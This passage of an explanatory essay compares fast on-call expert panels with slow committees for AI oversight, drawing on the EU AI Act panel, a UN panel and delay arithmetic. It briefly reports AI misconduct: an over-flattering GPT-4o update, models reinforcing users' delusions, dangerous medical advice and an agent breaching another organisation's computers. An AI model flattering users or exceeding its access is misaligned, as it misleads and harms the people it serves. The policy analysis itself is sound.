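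The proposal kept governments out of these quick reports but gave them a say over the annual one. A council of 40 states could add dissenting footnotes to that report, or change its wording by a two-thirds majority. This is sensible, because governments could influence the most important text without delaying the urgent ones.

The UN panel that governments eventually created has thematic briefs, which receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Neither the Oxford design nor the actual panel has a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that obliges experts to meet. Someone has to decide that a subject is urgent, and the Oxford design then requires only that the working groups finish sooner than their usual six months.

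Only the AI Office has to respond to an EU alert, and nobody has to respond to a UN brief. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body could receive alerts from several countries if its founders give it that job.

### Who can call the panel, and what happens next

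The EU requires 31 votes to issue an alert, a majority of all 60 members, because an alert can have serious consequences for a company. This is harder to reach than a majority of those who vote. Suppose 36 members reply in time and 80% of them are in favour. The alert fails with 29 votes, two short, because the 24 members who did not reply in effect count as votes against. The panel's rules of procedure have to cover voting by silence, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. Using this for alerts would solve the problem, but it might also let through alerts that most members had not read.

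Calling a meeting should be much easier than issuing an alert, because a needless meeting wastes only the members' time. Under the EU's rules, three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with outside witnesses. A panel's rules could reasonably let a similar number of members, a resident assessor or a company's head of safety call an urgent meeting. If only the company's managers can call the panel, they may avoid doing so when its advice would be embarrassing.

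Some triggers need no judgement. A company could agree to call its panel whenever one of its agents enters another organisation's computers, or whenever it receives three similar reports of dangerous medical advice in a week. Fixed triggers spare junior staff from having to persuade a manager that something odd is serious. They don't help with a new kind of problem, so people still need the right to call the panel for other reasons.

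The panel also needs members who are free to attend. A panel of 60 could be divided into ten groups, each on call for about five weeks a year. The group on call might lack the right specialist, so the organizer should be able to call on members of other groups too. If six members understand cyberattacks and each has an even chance of being free at three days' notice, at least one will be free 98% of the time, compared with 50% if the panel has only one such member.

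### Twelve days, or forty

Suppose staff take two days to sort a signal and decide that it is serious, three days to convene the panel, and seven days to get its advice:

2 + 3 + 7 = 12 days

The quarterly council in the earlier example takes 89 days on average. The panel can finish in 12, but only if members can see the relevant records and test the model from the first day. If nobody has agreed this in advance, getting access takes longer than everything else combined. The AI Office has two weeks to consider a request for documents and the company has another two weeks to answer, which adds 28 days and brings the total to 40. Convening the panel twice as fast would save a day and a half.

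The table applies these delays to a chatbot with a billion users who each have one conversation a week, and a fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000. The count of people affected starts on the day someone notices the fault. This assumes that the company acts as soon as it receives the advice.

| Arrangement | Days until the company acts | People who meet the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly council | 89 | About 127,000 |
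| Panel on call, access not agreed | 40 | About 57,000 |
| Panel on call, access agreed | 12 | About 17,000 |
| Same panel, but the company withdraws the update while it waits | 2 | About 3,000 |

The EU has done part of the preparation needed to call on experts at short notice. Panel members sign confidentiality declarations before they start work, and the Commission can appoint them as evaluators without an open call. It can also demand the same access to a model that the company's own employees have. But the Commission must still set terms and a deadline for each access request, and members who want to see a company's documents must first explain how they will protect them. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations, which could lead to more permanent arrangements.

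As the last row of the table shows, what happens before the panel advises matters a great deal. Usually the product stays in use, so any delay leaves users exposed to possible harm. A company could instead promise to restore the previous version of a chatbot whenever a trigger is met, unless the panel meets within five days and advises against it. This would cause little disruption after a small update, but far more if hospitals had built the model into their software. In that case, it might be enough for the company to stop accepting new customers.

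The EU's rules are weak on this point. They specify no consequence if the AI Office misses its two-week deadline. They also do not require the Office to tell the panel why it closed an alert, although it must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents.

A 12-day panel would be too slow for some problems. OpenAI began withdrawing its over-flattering GPT-4o update within days of launch, before such a panel could have advised it. The Hugging Face breach developed more slowly. If OpenAI's staff had sent the alert of 27 June to a 12-day panel, its advice would have arrived on 9 July, two days before the break-in began. With a 40-day process, the advice would have arrived on 6 August. Without a fixed trigger, though, the staff would probably not have sent the panel the alert.

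### What speed costs

Quick advice has to rely on the evidence available that week, which may be as wrong as the early accounts of OpenAI's monitoring. This matters less if the panel can openly revise its advice. The EU's rules require a secure system through which the panel can correct, modify or withdraw an alert. An urgent opinion could also carry a date, perhaps 30 days later, on which the panel must confirm or revise it. But a correction will not bring back the customers a company lost by withdrawing a product because of a mistaken warning.

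Calling the panel too often would wear its members out. Suppose a company's staff sort 200 signals a year, of which five are serious. A low threshold that catches 90% of the serious signals and 10% of the rest would result in 24 calls a year, only about one in five of them warranted. If each call requires seven days of advice, that is 168 days of work a year. A stricter threshold that catches 70% of the serious signals and 2% of the rest would result in about seven calls, nearly half of them warranted, but the company would miss one more serious problem each year. The low threshold would lose this advantage if members started skipping calls after a run of unwarranted ones, as they may.

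Whoever decides when to call the experts also controls what they discuss. In the EU, the AI Office has a lot of influence over the people who are supposed to alert it. The Office helps run the panel's secretariat and decides whether an alert is complete. The Commission chooses the members for each task, in consultation with the chair, and pays them only for tasks the Office has requested, so preparing an unrequested alert is unpaid. Members can still prepare one at any time, which is an important safeguard, but busy people will do less of this work than if the Commission paid for it.

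Panel members may have a personal interest in raising an alert, because an alert can lead to an evaluation that the Commission can appoint them to carry out. The Commission has to consider whether appointing them would compromise their other work for the panel. A simpler rule would bar anyone who drafted an alert from taking part in the evaluation that follows.

### What slow committees do better

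A slower committee can wait for better evidence when the existing evidence conflicts. For example, METR's estimates of how much the improvement in Anthropic's test scores had sped up depended heavily on the method. A panel with seven days would have to choose a method or report the whole range, while a committee with six months could ask a second group to repeat the analysis and find out why the methods give different results.

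Slow committees are also better suited to setting the thresholds that others apply quickly. The choice between calling the panel 24 times a year and seven times depends on how bad a missed problem might be, and people should not make it during an emergency. With only five serious problems a year, most months have none, so a committee needs at least a year of records to judge whether the monitors and the panel are working. A quarterly committee could do this without changing its schedule.

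Legitimacy across countries also takes time to build. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have more influence over who joined the UN panel and how it was run, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. A panel cannot settle such a disagreement in a week, but it can build legitimacy before an emergency. The EU spent almost a year choosing its panel's members and appointed people from across Europe and beyond, so an urgent opinion from them should carry more weight than one from a group that a company assembled overnight.

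The main danger of splitting the work is that information gets lost between the two groups, as it did between OpenAI's teams before the Hugging Face breach. A slow committee might set thresholds without knowing why the fast panel kept ignoring them, and each group might assume the other was watching a particular risk. A few people could serve on both, but this would add to the workload of experts who already have too many roles.

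### Making the release wait

Some critics would rather slow down releases than speed up the experts. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) reviews 130 studies and concludes that oversight fails largely because it comes after the fact. It proposes fixed checks that automatically stop any release that breaches a critical safety condition. Good results elsewhere could not make up for a failed check, and engineers in a hurry could not override the decision.

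If the law required approval before release, a slow review would hold back the model instead of exposing users to risk, as when a committee has the power to delay a launch. The requirement would also apply to rivals, so careful companies would not lose customers to careless ones. The EU has not gone this far, and companies can release a general-purpose model without its approval.

However, a review of past failures cannot show how many harmful releases the new checks would prevent. Amin and colleagues cite the Hugging Face breach as a reason to act earlier, but the breach happened during testing, so a check at release would not have stopped it. A check before testing might have helped, and the proposal does include one before training.

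Delaying a model's release can also harm users. In Transluce's simulated conversations, the newest models reinforced delusions far less often than GPT-4o did. If a mandatory review had held up one of these safer models for six weeks, people would have spent those weeks talking to a worse one. Reviews would also need at least four teams working at once, because the four largest American developers together released a major model about every 13 days in 2026 and each review would take 44 days.

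Even a long review will miss some faults that appear only in use, such as a user's growing dependence over months of ordinary conversations. A gradual release is better for dealing with these faults than a longer wait. If a company gives a new chatbot to 1% of its billion users, a fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000 will occur about 100 times in the first week instead of 10,000. Those 100 cases may be enough for monitors to find the fault and for a panel on call to consider it before everyone else gets the chatbot. Amin and colleagues also want monitoring to continue after release, so their approach is compatible with a gradual release.

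Gradual release does not work for open-weight models because a developer cannot take them back. The case for compulsory review is strongest for these models, and six weeks is a short delay for a model that people may use for years.
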